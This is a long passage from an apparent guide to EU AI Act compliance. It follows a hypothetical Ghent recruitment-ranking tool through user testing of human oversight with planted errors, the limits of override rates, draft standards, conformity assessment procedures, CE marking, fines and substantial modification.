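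The experiment also suggests that a warning may not be enough. The researchers told the professionals that the generic model took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That is a clearer warning than most instruction manuals would contain, yet the professionals still followed the generic model as often as the fair one. However, they had a financial reason to do so, because the researchers paid for performance and the generic model predicted it more accurately (91% against 85%).

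Experiments with clinicians show over-reliance more directly, because each case has an accepted right answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In the main set of 40 images, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists also became less accurate when an AI gave them a wrong answer.

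It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave participants case files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 review and found that, on average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to beat the person alone where people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. The second case is a concern for human oversight because employers mostly buy software that they expect to outperform their staff.

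At least some of this may apply to trained recruiters at work. Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice on the radiologists but did not remove it, and the HR professionals did not discount a model they knew to be biased. The Ghent company therefore can't assume that its half-day course will solve the problem.

The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to how often other users will miss errors. The radiologists saw wrong advice in 30% of the main set, which is far more than a working product should give, and people usually miss more errors when errors are rare. The HR professionals chose between short profiles for an adding-up task and earned about six euros. A recruiter at the supermarket chain reads whole CVs, knows the vacancy and can ask a colleague, but also has a manager's deadline to meet. Some of these differences make missed errors more likely and others less likely,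 so the company has to test its own tool with the kind of people who will use it.

### A test an assessor could accept

The AI Act doesn't expressly require a user test, and no official protocol exists. The company can design its own test from the same elements as any controlled experiment, first defining the error that recruiters should catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, does this in a hiring example. Software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100, and the main risk is that it rates an applicant below their actual suitability. For the ranking tool, the equivalent error is scoring a suitable applicant below the cut-off of 60, and a recruiter catches it by inviting the applicant anyway.

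The company then needs files that contain known errors. It could get permission to use old CVs that three experienced recruiters have judged suitable, remove the names, and give some of the CVs wrong scores between 30 and 55. A perfect CV with a score of 3 would be too easy to spot. The errors should resemble the tool's real failures, such as misreading a French diploma or a CV with an unusual layout, and the highlighted passages should match the wrong score. Somebody who did not design the screen should choose the errors, because the designers know which ones it makes visible.

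Langer and colleagues point out that many oversight decisions have no agreed right answer. Planting errors partly solves this problem, because the company knows which scores it changed. But if it uses only clear cases, the test will be easier than real recruitment, where many applicants are borderline. The company could include borderline CVs and report those results separately.

The participants should be recruiters from several customers, with only the normal training course. They should know they are taking part in a test, but not how many errors it contains. They should work at the pace the instructions prescribe, three minutes per file for five hours a day, because a fresh recruiter with ten files will find more errors than a tired one with a hundred. If the company knows that some customers allow only 36 seconds per file, it should test that pace as well, since such use is foreseeable.

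The rate of errors is harder to decide. In the validation example, ten of every 1,000 applicants were suitable but fell below the cut-off. At that rate, 400 planted errors would require 40,000 files and 2,000 hours of reading. If the company plants five errors per 100 files instead, it needs 8,000 files and 400 hours, which is four days each for 20 recruiters. The higher rate makes errors easier to find, so the result will probably be too favourable. The company could have a few recruiters work at the natural rate to estimate the size of this effect.

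A comparison group should read the same CVs without scores, in order of arrival. Suppose these recruiters invite 85% of all suitable applicants. Recruiters with the tool invite 95% of the suitable applicants it flags, and 75% of those it ranks too low. Since the tool flags 90 of every 100 suitable applicants, they invite

0.95 × 90 + 0.75 × 10 = 93

of them, compared with 85 without the tool. On balance the tool helps. But the ten applicants below the cut-off would have had an 85% chance of an interview without the tool, and have only a 75% chance with it. If most of them have foreign diplomas, the company has a discrimination problem despite the better total. Without a comparison group it would have seen only the 75%.

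### Why the override rate misleads

The test should measure how many of the system's errors recruiters catch, how often they wrongly override a correct output, and how long they take. Companies often prefer to report the override rate, the share of outputs that people reject, because the software can log it automatically and nobody has to know the right answer. An override rate of zero over several months is a reason to investigate, but a rate above zero is little evidence of whether oversight works.

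Suppose two teams of recruiters each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and each team overrides 50.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 35 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 15 of 960 | 45 of 960 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | 80 |

If two teams override a tool equally often, an inspector who sees only the override rate can't tell them apart, even if Team A's overrides halve the number of errors and Team B's double it. With Team B, the employer would have done better to accept every output of the tool.

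The override rate also depends on the quality of the tool. If a new version makes fewer mistakes, good recruiters will override it less often, and the falling rate will look like growing complacency. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals went against even clear recommendations about 45% of the time. That would look like active human oversight on a compliance dashboard, although the generic models' discrimination was still affecting decisions.

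Reading time matters because a company can raise the catch rate by giving reviewers longer with each file. If recruiters catch 90% of the errors when they spend six minutes per file, but the instructions allow only three, the test doesn't show how many they would catch in practice. A sudden drop in reading time during the test also shows when people stop paying attention, which can help the company decide how long a shift should be.

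### A pass mark of 70%

Before the test, the company decides that recruiters must catch at least 70% of the planted errors. To allow for chance, it requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 70%. It has to justify the figure. For example, at a catch rate of 70%, three of every 100 suitable applicants would be rejected because their score was too low, and the company might show that recruiters without the tool overlook more than three in 100.

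Suppose the recruiters catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 86%, using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. The true rate could easily be below the 70% pass mark, so the company has not shown that oversight meets it, but the result doesn't show that oversight fails either. With only 40 errors, recruiters would have to catch at least 34 to pass.

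If they catch 300 of 400, the rate is again 75%, but the interval now runs from about 70.5% to 79%, and the company passes.

This calculation treats the 400 judgements as independent, which they would be if 400 recruiters had each judged one planted error. In fact, 20 recruiters judged 20 errors each. Some recruiters are more careful than others, so a recruiter who caught the first five errors will probably catch the sixth. The later judgements then add less information than they would if they came from new people. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

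design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* measures how similar one person's judgements are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for complete similarity. Even with a small *ρ* of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 400 judgements are worth about as much as 205 independent ones, and the company no longer passes.

| Result | Independent judgements | 95% interval | Shown to reach 70%? |
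|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40, one per recruiter | 40 | 60% to 86% | No |
| 300 of 400, one per recruiter | 400 | 70.5% to 79% | Yes |
| 300 of 400, 20 recruiters with 20 each | about 205 | 69% to 80% | No |

Testing more recruiters on fewer planted errors each helps. With 40 recruiters and ten errors each, the lower end rises to 69.6%, still just short. The company would have to plant more errors as well, or improve the tool's screen so that recruiters catch more than 75% of them. The CVs can cause the same problem as the recruiters. If all 20 recruiters see the same 20 planted CVs, one unusually obvious error raises everybody's score, so the company should use a large and varied set of CVs.

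An assessor reading the report should ask how many people took part, as well as how many errors they judged. The assessor should also check that the company set the pass mark before the test and reported every attempt, including failed ones.

This is a serious expense for a firm of forty people. The 400 hours equal ten weeks of one person's full-time work, not counting the comparison group or the analysis. Langer and colleagues point out that such studies also need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. They consider it an open question how often a company should repeat a test, for example after an update or a change of staff. Several small providers could share the cost of a common set of CVs and a protocol, and a standard would be the natural place to set out the protocol.

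### The draft standard on human oversight

The standards bodies are preparing such a standard as prEN 18229-3. Until early 2026, human oversight shared a draft with logging and transparency, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. AESIA's guide to human oversight, revised in December 2025, still refers to the combined draft. DIN published the separate draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October.

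DIN's published contents list shows how the draft turns Article 14 into separate clauses. A provider starts from risk scenarios, works out how quickly a person has to react, and considers what happens if overseers are overloaded or nobody can intervene in real time. The draft then covers three kinds of measure: review after the fact, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing the system to a safe state. Where a provider leaves measures to the deployer, the draft sets conditions for this and limits on the remaining risk. For remote biometric identification, it covers technical ways to block unreviewed matches and keep the two reviewers independent.

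The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another titled "Testing for automation bias", so the drafters evidently consider awareness and testing separate. This supports the stricter reading of Article 14 that Laux and Ruschemeier defend, under which a warning in the manual is not enough. But both clauses fit on a single page with the start of the next subject, which leaves little room to specify the number of participants, the rate of planted errors or a pass mark. Providers will probably have to choose these themselves even after the standard appears.

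EN 18286, the quality management standard, gives some idea of the timing. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. According to ETUC, the draft did not receive enough support from the national members and drew 1,288 comments. The standards bodies still adopted a revised version in July, and the Commission's citation took effect in October, eight and a half months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would create a presumption of conformity from about June 2027. A provider that waits for it would then have about five months to recruit participants, run a test and correct any faults before the rules for Annex III start.

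ISO/IEC 42105, an international document, will give guidance on human oversight. It was in its final ballot in February 2026, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July. Because it is guidance, it will contain no requirements for an assessor to check, though a company could use it to plan its oversight measures.

### What medical device makers already do

Makers of medical devices have tested products with users for years under the standard IEC 62366-1. The manufacturer lists the situations where a user's mistake could cause harm, tries out early designs with small groups, and then evaluates the final design with representative users in realistic conditions. For an infusion pump, nurses might have to set a dose while an alarm sounds. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 participants from each user group.

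Fifteen participants are enough to discover most of the common problems. If a confusing button misleads one user in five, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. The manufacturer then finds out why it happened and changes the button, usually without needing to know whether the true rate is 15% or 25%.

The Ghent company should run this kind of test first, because it costs little and will reveal misunderstandings, such as recruiters reading the score as a probability. But it can't replace the test with planted errors. It is obvious that a nurse who enters ten times the right dose has made a mistake, but a recruiter can reject a good bookkeeper with a score of 41 while using every button correctly. That kind of failure can only be measured as a rate over many files, and 15 people reviewing one file each are too few to establish whether the rate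 is above 70%.

The maker of the X-ray software has an easier task because it already has to recruit radiologists for its usability evaluation. In the same sessions, it could show them images with deliberately wrong markings. The results would then count as evidence under both device law and Article 14.

### Can people oversee a system that is usually right?

Some critics doubt that any test will show that human oversight works. Ben Green, who also co-wrote the 2019 experiment on risk scores, argued in 2022 that evidence does not support policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms, and that such policies give a false sense of security. Oversight also becomes harder as systems improve. If a system gives one file in 100 a wrongly low score, a recruiter who reads 100 files a day sees one such error a day. If a better version makes two such errors per 1,000 files, the recruiter sees one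 per five-day week. On the other four days, reading the low-ranked CVs attentively turns up no errors, and most people will learn to stop doing it.

A lower catch rate doesn't always mean more harm. If a tool makes ten errors and recruiters catch 75% of them, 2.5 remain on average. If a more accurate tool makes two errors and recruiters catch only 20%, 1.6 remain. Applicants are slightly better off in the second case, but only because the tool is more accurate, so the company can't present the recruiter as an effective safeguard in its risk file.

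One reply to the critics is that better interfaces can keep people attentive. Langer and colleagues suggest comparing designs in controlled experiments. The company could show the score immediately to half of the participants, and to the other half only after they have recorded an opinion. Suppose the delay raises the catch rate from 60% to 80% but adds a minute per file. For 1,000 applicants, that is almost 17 extra hours, and a customer who bought the tool to save time may switch the delay off. The evidence for a better design therefore has to include the time it adds, and the company has to decide whether customers may disable it.

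Another approach is to rely less on the individual overseer. The law firm DLA Piper recommends a second reviewer or escalation to senior management for high-stakes decisions, along with appeal channels. It also wants companies to record and analyse overrides. After the Joint Research Centre's experiment, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) called for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses the biases of both people and AI. It also proposed giving decision-makers data on their own performance. This would address a complaint from professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed, who said they never learned whether their decisions had been right. They also asked for guidance on when to override.

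Organisational checks can also find patterns that no single recruiter sees, but usually only after the employer has rejected people, who benefit only if the employer reopens their files. The professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines, so a second reviewer from the same department may repeat the first one's priorities. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the AI Act for lacking provisions on organisational oversight, though they still think that a human safeguard seems preferable to none from a regulator's point of view.

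Requiring proof that human oversight works before a system is used answers the critics most directly, because companies can then test whether the critics' objection holds. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act assumes designers have made oversight effective, and points to self-driving cars that let their operators become distracted for long periods. It calls for testing each high-risk application. Green similarly proposes that before a public agency uses an algorithm, it should justify the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public should then have a say.

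A test before release can show when oversight doesn't work even under good conditions, but it can't guarantee that recruiters will be as attentive after two years with the tool as they were in their first week. If recruiters catch only 40% of the planted errors with every version of the screen, the company can no longer cite their review as the safeguard for applicants with foreign diplomas. It has to correct how the tool reads those diplomas or exclude vacancies where they are common from the intended purpose.

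## Carrying out the assessment and declaring conformity

The Ghent company now has a technical file on its ranking tool, written procedures and test reports, but someone still has to carry out the conformity assessment. Recruitment tools go through internal control, so the company chooses who does it.

### Internal control, step by step

*Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure in three steps. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. Finally, it verifies that the system's design and development process and its monitoring after release are consistent with the documentation.

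AESIA, the Spanish supervision agency, expands these points into practical advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline* (2025). The provider checks that its quality management system includes all thirteen elements of Article 17. A company that follows EN 18286 can work through the standard's clauses, because the drafters turned the article into auditable controls, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.

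AESIA advises the provider to collect all the technical documentation, check that it covers each requirement, and then assess each requirement by whatever method suits it. Reading may be enough for the instructions for use, while robustness needs a test. The provider should record every check, because a market surveillance authority can ask for the records.

In the last step, the assessor compares the file with what the company actually did. If, according to the file, the engineers removed career gaps from the scoring model's inputs, the code history should show when. Monitoring is harder to check because it starts only after release. The company could rehearse it by feeding in a month of invented results in which invitations to people with foreign diplomas suddenly fall, and seeing whether the employee named in the monitoring plan notices.

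### What Annex VI leaves open

Annex VI does not prevent the engineer who built the scoring model from assessing it. AESIA wants qualified staff who know the system, and in a company of forty people most such staff helped to build it. A careful provider can let the engineers explain and demonstrate the tool while a colleague from another department, or a consultant, decides each finding. That person should have the power to block the release and no bonus that depends on the launch date.

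It is also unclear how thoroughly the provider must test the system. On a literal reading, the provider could complete the assessment without running the software, since Annex VI refers to "the information contained in the technical documentation". This would be risky, because Article 16 requires the system itself to comply.

The assessor should at least repeat some of the tests on the exact build that the company will sell. Suppose the assessor repeats 30 of the 400 comparisons between CVs with and without a career break. If one in ten of the recorded results is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is about one in four. Thirty repeats will therefore probably reveal frequent errors but may miss a few isolated ones, and a single mismatch is reason enough to repeat all 400.

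A planned European standard, prEN 18285, should provide more detail. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists the standard's contents, including the types of evidence for each requirement, advice on sampling and report templates. VDE, a German technology organisation, sells consulting on these assessments. The standard is mainly for notified bodies, but a provider that assesses itself could borrow the templates. Until the standard is available, the company has to design its own report, which should contain the build number, the assessor's name, and every failed check and its correction.

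### A question set for recruitment tools

The requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk systems for uses as different as exam grading and border control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns them into questions about recruitment tools that use another company's language model.

Researchers in Pisa developed the questions with software developers and compliance staff at a bank. They first agreed on terms and on a scenario in which an outside model, used without further training, reads CVs, scores applicants and helps draw up a shortlist. They then split each article into separate requirements and wrote questions for each through repeated exchanges between the researchers and the bank's staff. Finally, they looked for information that a provider would need but might not get from the model's supplier. The resulting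 checklist has 94 items with 488 questions and covers Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV.

The questions are too specific for a generic answer. On test data, a provider has to explain which languages the system supports, how it verified any translation, and how it chose the labels that define a correct result. On human oversight, Punzi and colleagues ask which tools, such as counterfactuals, help overseers interpret the output. On robustness, they ask whether the provider has identified events in which a fault in an outside system causes errors in the provider's own system.

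Most of the questions have no pass mark, so the Ghent company has to add its own acceptance criteria. It also needs another checklist for the quality management system, because the questions don't cover Article 17. One question cites Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment deleted, so the company should check Article 4a instead.

Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the question set in user studies. They also want to involve job applicants and civil society groups, who took no part in writing it and might have asked different questions.

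Some questions may be impossible to answer, because the supplier of a general-purpose model must give authorities detailed documentation on request but owes companies that build on the model only a shorter, high-level version. Access to further information depends on the written agreement with the supplier, and Punzi and colleagues note that the AI Office has not published its voluntary model terms for such agreements. The Ghent company can still test the model from outside, for instance by deleting one item at a time from a CV and observing how the output changes.

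### Part of an assessment of the ranking tool

Suppose the company's head of customer support assesses version 3.2, with help from an outside auditor. Part of their report could look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence | Finding | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 17, test procedure | Dates of acceptance criteria and tests for three releases | Met: the criteria came first each time | None |
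| Article 9, career breaks | Report on 400 pairs of CVs, and the assessor's repeat of 30 pairs | Met: the repeat gave the same results | None |
| Article 10, foreign diplomas | Test set with 20 suitable applicants who have foreign diplomas | **Not met:** sensitivity for this group could be anywhere from 53% to 89% | Expand the group to 200 and repeat the test |
| Article 12, logs | Attempt to reconstruct 30 rankings from the logs | Met: all 30 match | None |
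| Article 14, lock on "Reject" | Attempts to reject unopened CVs by every available route | **Not met:** the connection to customers' software accepts such rejections | Block them there too, and try every route again |
| Article 14, catching low scores | Test in which 20 recruiters caught 300 of 400 planted errors | **Not met:** the lower end of the interval is 69%, and the pass mark is 70% | Improve the screen and repeat the test with new recruiters and CVs |
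| Article 15, outside language model | Test on 300 French-language diplomas, and the supplier's release notes | **Not met:** the supplier has changed the model, which now misreads 27 diplomas instead of 12; the limit is 15 | Return to the earlier model or adapt the extraction, then repeat the test |
| Article 72, monitoring | Monitoring plan and a rehearsal | **Not met:** the alert went to an employee who left in May | Name a successor and repeat the rehearsal |

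The company can't release the tool until it has fixed all of these failures, because a good result on career breaks doesn't make up for a flaw in the lock. It set the pass mark before the test, so it can't argue that 69% is close enough, though this is the result it will be most tempted to dispute. It also has to keep the failed attempt in the report.

The corrections affect one another. A change in how the tool extracts diplomas alters what the scoring model receives, so the company has to repeat the career-break test, which version 3.2 narrowly passed. It makes sense to leave the recruiters' test until all the software corrections are finished, because it takes 400 hours and a later change to the scores or the screen could make its result useless.

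### Assessment by a notified body

The provider of the stadium software currently needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII*, a page of its online guide to the Act, describes the procedure. Jacobs and colleagues observe that this procedure largely mirrors Module H1 of product law, in which the assessor approves a manufacturer's quality system and examines the product's design.

The last column of the table shows which steps apply to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices, now that the European Parliament and Council have amended Article 43(3).

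| Step | What happens | Point of Annex VII | Section A products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality system | The provider applies with its procedures and the files of all systems they cover; the notified body audits them against Article 17 | 3 | Yes, since 2026 |
| Application for the AI system | The provider submits the technical documentation | 4.1, 4.2 | No, product law has its own application |
| File and data | The notified body examines the file and, where relevant, the data sets | 4.3 | Yes |
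| Further tests | The notified body asks for more evidence or does its own tests | 4.4 | Yes |
| Model | The notified body inspects the model as a last resort | 4.5 | Yes |
| Decision | The notified body issues a certificate or refuses with reasons | 4.6 | Only the paragraph on unsuitable training data |
| Changes | The notified body assesses later changes to the AI system | 4.7 | No, product law has its own rules |
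| Surveillance | The notified body audits the quality system periodically | 5 | Yes, since 2026 |

In both applications, the provider declares that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body, so it can't apply to several and wait for the most lenient. For the stadium software, the notified body could use its access to the data sets to count how many test photographs show people at night or in the rain. The notified body can also make the provider carry out further tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to do adequate tests itself.

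The notified body can see the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary, it has exhausted all other reasonable means, and it gives reasons for the request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. These conditions protect providers against needless disclosure, but the two sides may disagree about when other means are exhausted, because it is always possible to propose another test. A provider that has built its system on another company's closed model may also not have the parameters to hand over.

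If the system passes, the notified body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate, which can include conditions. If the body refuses to issue a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. According to AESIA, a provider can appeal against a refusal, but it can't submit a new application without changing the system or its documentation.

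Annex VII requires "periodic" audits after certification, during which the notified body may test certified systems again, but it doesn't set an interval. For medical devices, AESIA describes annual audits, unannounced visits and a full review every five years.

AESIA's guide predates the 2026 amendment, so its list of steps for Section A products omits the audit of the quality system and the later surveillance. The maker of the X-ray software should follow the amended article. The software will be certified under device law, because the rule on AI Act certificates doesn't apply to products. This leaves a small gap, since Annex VII allows repeat tests during surveillance only for systems with an AI Act certificate. Under a literal reading, the notified body would have to rely on device law to test the X-ray software again, which the legislature probably didn't intend.

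### Pilot assessments, time and cost

The first trial run of these procedures took place in Spain, where Spanish companies entered twelve high-risk systems in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where companies develop and test systems with guidance from the authorities. AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) describes simulated conformity assessments in six sectors, including employment and biometrics. The participants checked their documentation and human oversight, and tested for robustness, error rates and demographic bias.

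Eleven systems, out of 44 original applications, completed Spain's AI sandbox, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The companies behind them received diplomas at a ceremony in June 2026. The two announcements don't report how many systems met every requirement, which failures were most common or how many hours the work took, which is what other companies would most like to know. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* calls the sandbox a "theoretical testing environment", so a diploma shows that a company has practised the procedure but is not evidence that its system conforms.

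The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites Deirdre Ahern's finding that in August 2025 Spain was the only member state with a working AI sandbox. The amended Act gives every member state until 2 August 2027 to have one running, alone or with others. If Belgium waits until then, the Ghent company will have four months to use the sandbox before the rules for recruitment tools start. Sandbox reports can speed up a later assessment because authorities and notified bodies must take them into account.

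No official figure exists for how long an assessment under the AI Act takes. AESIA reports that Spanish medical device assessments used to take 6 to 12 months on average and now take up to 18. If an AI Act assessment also took 18 months, the maker of a new biometric system would have had to apply by June 2026 to have a certificate when the rules start in December 2027. No notified body for the AI Act existed when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025.

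The official cost estimates date from before the Commission proposed the Act. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces them from the draft impact assessment: €6,000 to €7,000 per system to meet the requirements, €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, and €1,000 to €2,000 a day to audit the quality management system. The board, which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, complained that the draft did not clearly justify these figures or give their sources.

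The estimates also leave out the cost of setting up a quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff justify this by saying that most AI companies already have one. The analyst Ben Mueller's own estimate puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of euros. His figure seems high for a company that can manage with a shared folder and a monthly meeting, but the official figures look too low. At an assumed €40 an hour, the Ghent company's 400-hour test with recruiters costs €16,000, which is more than the sum of the highest estimates for meeting the requirements and verifying them.

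### Declaration, CE marking and registration

Once the company has corrected every failure, it signs the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. The declaration identifies the system and the provider, lists any harmonised standards applied, and states that the provider is solely responsible for issuing it. Because the ranking tool processes personal data, the company must also declare that the tool complies with data-protection law. Internal control doesn't cover that law, so the company needs a separate review before it signs.

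The company keeps the declaration and its quality management system documents for ten years, as it does the technical file. Both the company and the supermarket chain must keep logs for at least six months.

The provider then adds the CE marking. Software supplied digitally carries a digital marking, which customers must be able to reach easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the procedure, its identification number follows the marking. The Ghent company's marking has no number, so an informed buyer can tell that the company assessed the tool itself.

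Before release, the company also registers itself and the tool in the EU database under Article 49. The entry describes the tool's intended purpose and the data it uses, outlines how it works, and includes the declaration and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant could read in it that recruiters are supposed to open every CV, and ask the supermarket chain whether they did. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Entries on police, migration and border control systems go into a section that the public can't see, while providers of systems for critical infrastructure register them nationally. Products that are high-risk only under Annex I don't have to be registered in the database.

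### Certificates and the emergency exception

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate is valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I products. The notified body can extend it for periods of the same length after a new assessment. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time. A declaration based on internal control has no expiry date, though the provider must keep it up to date.

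Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to let a specific system onto its national market before the assessment is complete if there are exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life, health or key infrastructure. For example, the authority could authorise software that sorts emergency calls during a flood, but a shortage of recruiters would not justify authorising recruitment software. The authorisation is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

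The authority may grant the exception only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements of Section 2. It therefore has to decide quickly much the same question that the postponed assessment is meant to answer. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request authorisation during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard the results. For Section A products, only the exceptions in product law apply.

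### How an authority can overturn the result

A provider's declaration doesn't bind the authorities. Anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the rules, including an applicant who suspects that the tool misread a diploma, can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority may also act on an incident report or inspect the tool on its own initiative.

The simplest failures are formal, such as a missing CE marking, declaration or registration. The authority sets a deadline for correcting them and can restrict or withdraw the tool if the company misses it.

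Under Article 79, the authority evaluates the tool against the Act's requirements if it has reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It can examine the documentation and data sets, but it can demand the source code only after showing that other means are insufficient. A notified body must show the same before it can access a model. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies can obtain the documents through the market surveillance authority, and can request a technical test if the documents aren't enough to determine whether discrimination occurred.

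When the authority finds that the tool doesn't comply, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. Retraining the scoring model and repeating the recruiters' test would take longer, so the company would probably have to take the tool off the market in the meantime. The company must apply the correction everywhere in the Union.

If the company fails to act, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries have to take appropriate measures. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether it was justified.

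Under Article 82, an authority can require measures against a system that meets every requirement but still presents a risk. Suppose the ranking tool passes all its tests, and then most large employers in Ghent adopt it. A suitable applicant overlooked by one employer might previously have found work at another, but now the tool repeats the same error with each application, which testing a single employer's recruitment would not reveal.

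The AI Office takes the authority's place if, for instance, a company builds a recruitment tool on its own general-purpose model and sells it. The Office can accept binding commitments from the company instead of pursuing the case. It can also enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and member states adopt the detailed rules. According to *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's copy of the consolidated text, the maximum fine for breaching most duties, including the duty to carry out a conformity assessment, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

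The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies. The 2026 amendment extended the lower limit to small mid-caps. If the Ghent company has a turnover of €4 million, it can be fined up to €120,000 for releasing a tool that doesn't comply, and up to €40,000 for misleading an inspector about it. Losing its main product for several months would probably hurt the company more than either fine.

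The amendment also added Article 25(4), on written agreements with suppliers, to the duties that carry a maximum fine of 3%. A large supplier that refuses to agree on the information its customer needs for the assessment therefore risks being fined itself.

When authorities set the fine, they consider how serious the breach was, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and what precautions it took. A report that includes the failed recruiters' test and the changes that followed would count in the company's favour. If an inspector instead found that somebody had lowered the pass mark from 70% to 69% on the day of the result, the company would find it hard to argue that the breach was unintentional.

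## Changes that require a new assessment

The Ghent company's declaration of conformity covers one version of its ranking tool. The company will soon want to change it, as customers report faults, the job market shifts, and the supplier of the language model releases a new model. Most changes need only an entry in the technical file and some repeated tests. But under the AI Act, a substantial modification makes the tool a new system, which needs its own conformity assessment.

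### The test for substantial modification

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the requirements of Section 2 or modifies the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, while a change covered by the original assessment does not. According to Article 43(4), in the European Commission's online guide, this applies even if only the current deployer will use the modified system.

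The rule covers changes that "affect" compliance, and Recital 128 is stricter still, because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the existing evidence no longer shows that the system meets a requirement. Almost every update slightly changes some accuracy figure, so the company would be reassessing its tool all year if every measurable shift counted. The rule would also be pointless if it covered only outright breaches, since the company may not release a version that breaches the requirements anyway.

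Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on product rules. Under the guide's test, a modification is substantial if the original risk assessment did not foresee it and it changes the nature of a hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Under the guide, manufacturers also do not have to repeat tests in a new assessment on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

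In June 2026 the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to Schnurr. He wants them to combine general criteria with lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as the medical device authorities have done for software. He also points to the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, under which the test is whether an update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. For the ranking tool, the equivalent test is whether an update creates a new way of overlooking suitable applicants or makes a known one more common.

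Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported. He warns that a strict threshold would discourage companies from improving their systems. As a safeguard, he suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. If each quarterly update lowers sensitivity for applicants with foreign diplomas by one percentage point, it will have fallen by eight points after two years, even though no single update looks alarming. The company can prevent this without waiting for a periodic check by comparing each new version with the one it assessed as well as with the previous one.

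### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them under point 2(f) of Annex IV. That point requires a detailed description of the planned changes and of the technical solutions that keep the system compliant.

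The ranking tool doesn't learn while recruiters use it. Engineers retrain it and release a new version, so the exception for systems that keep learning in use doesn't quite fit. The company hardly needs the exception, though, because the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) already excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment.

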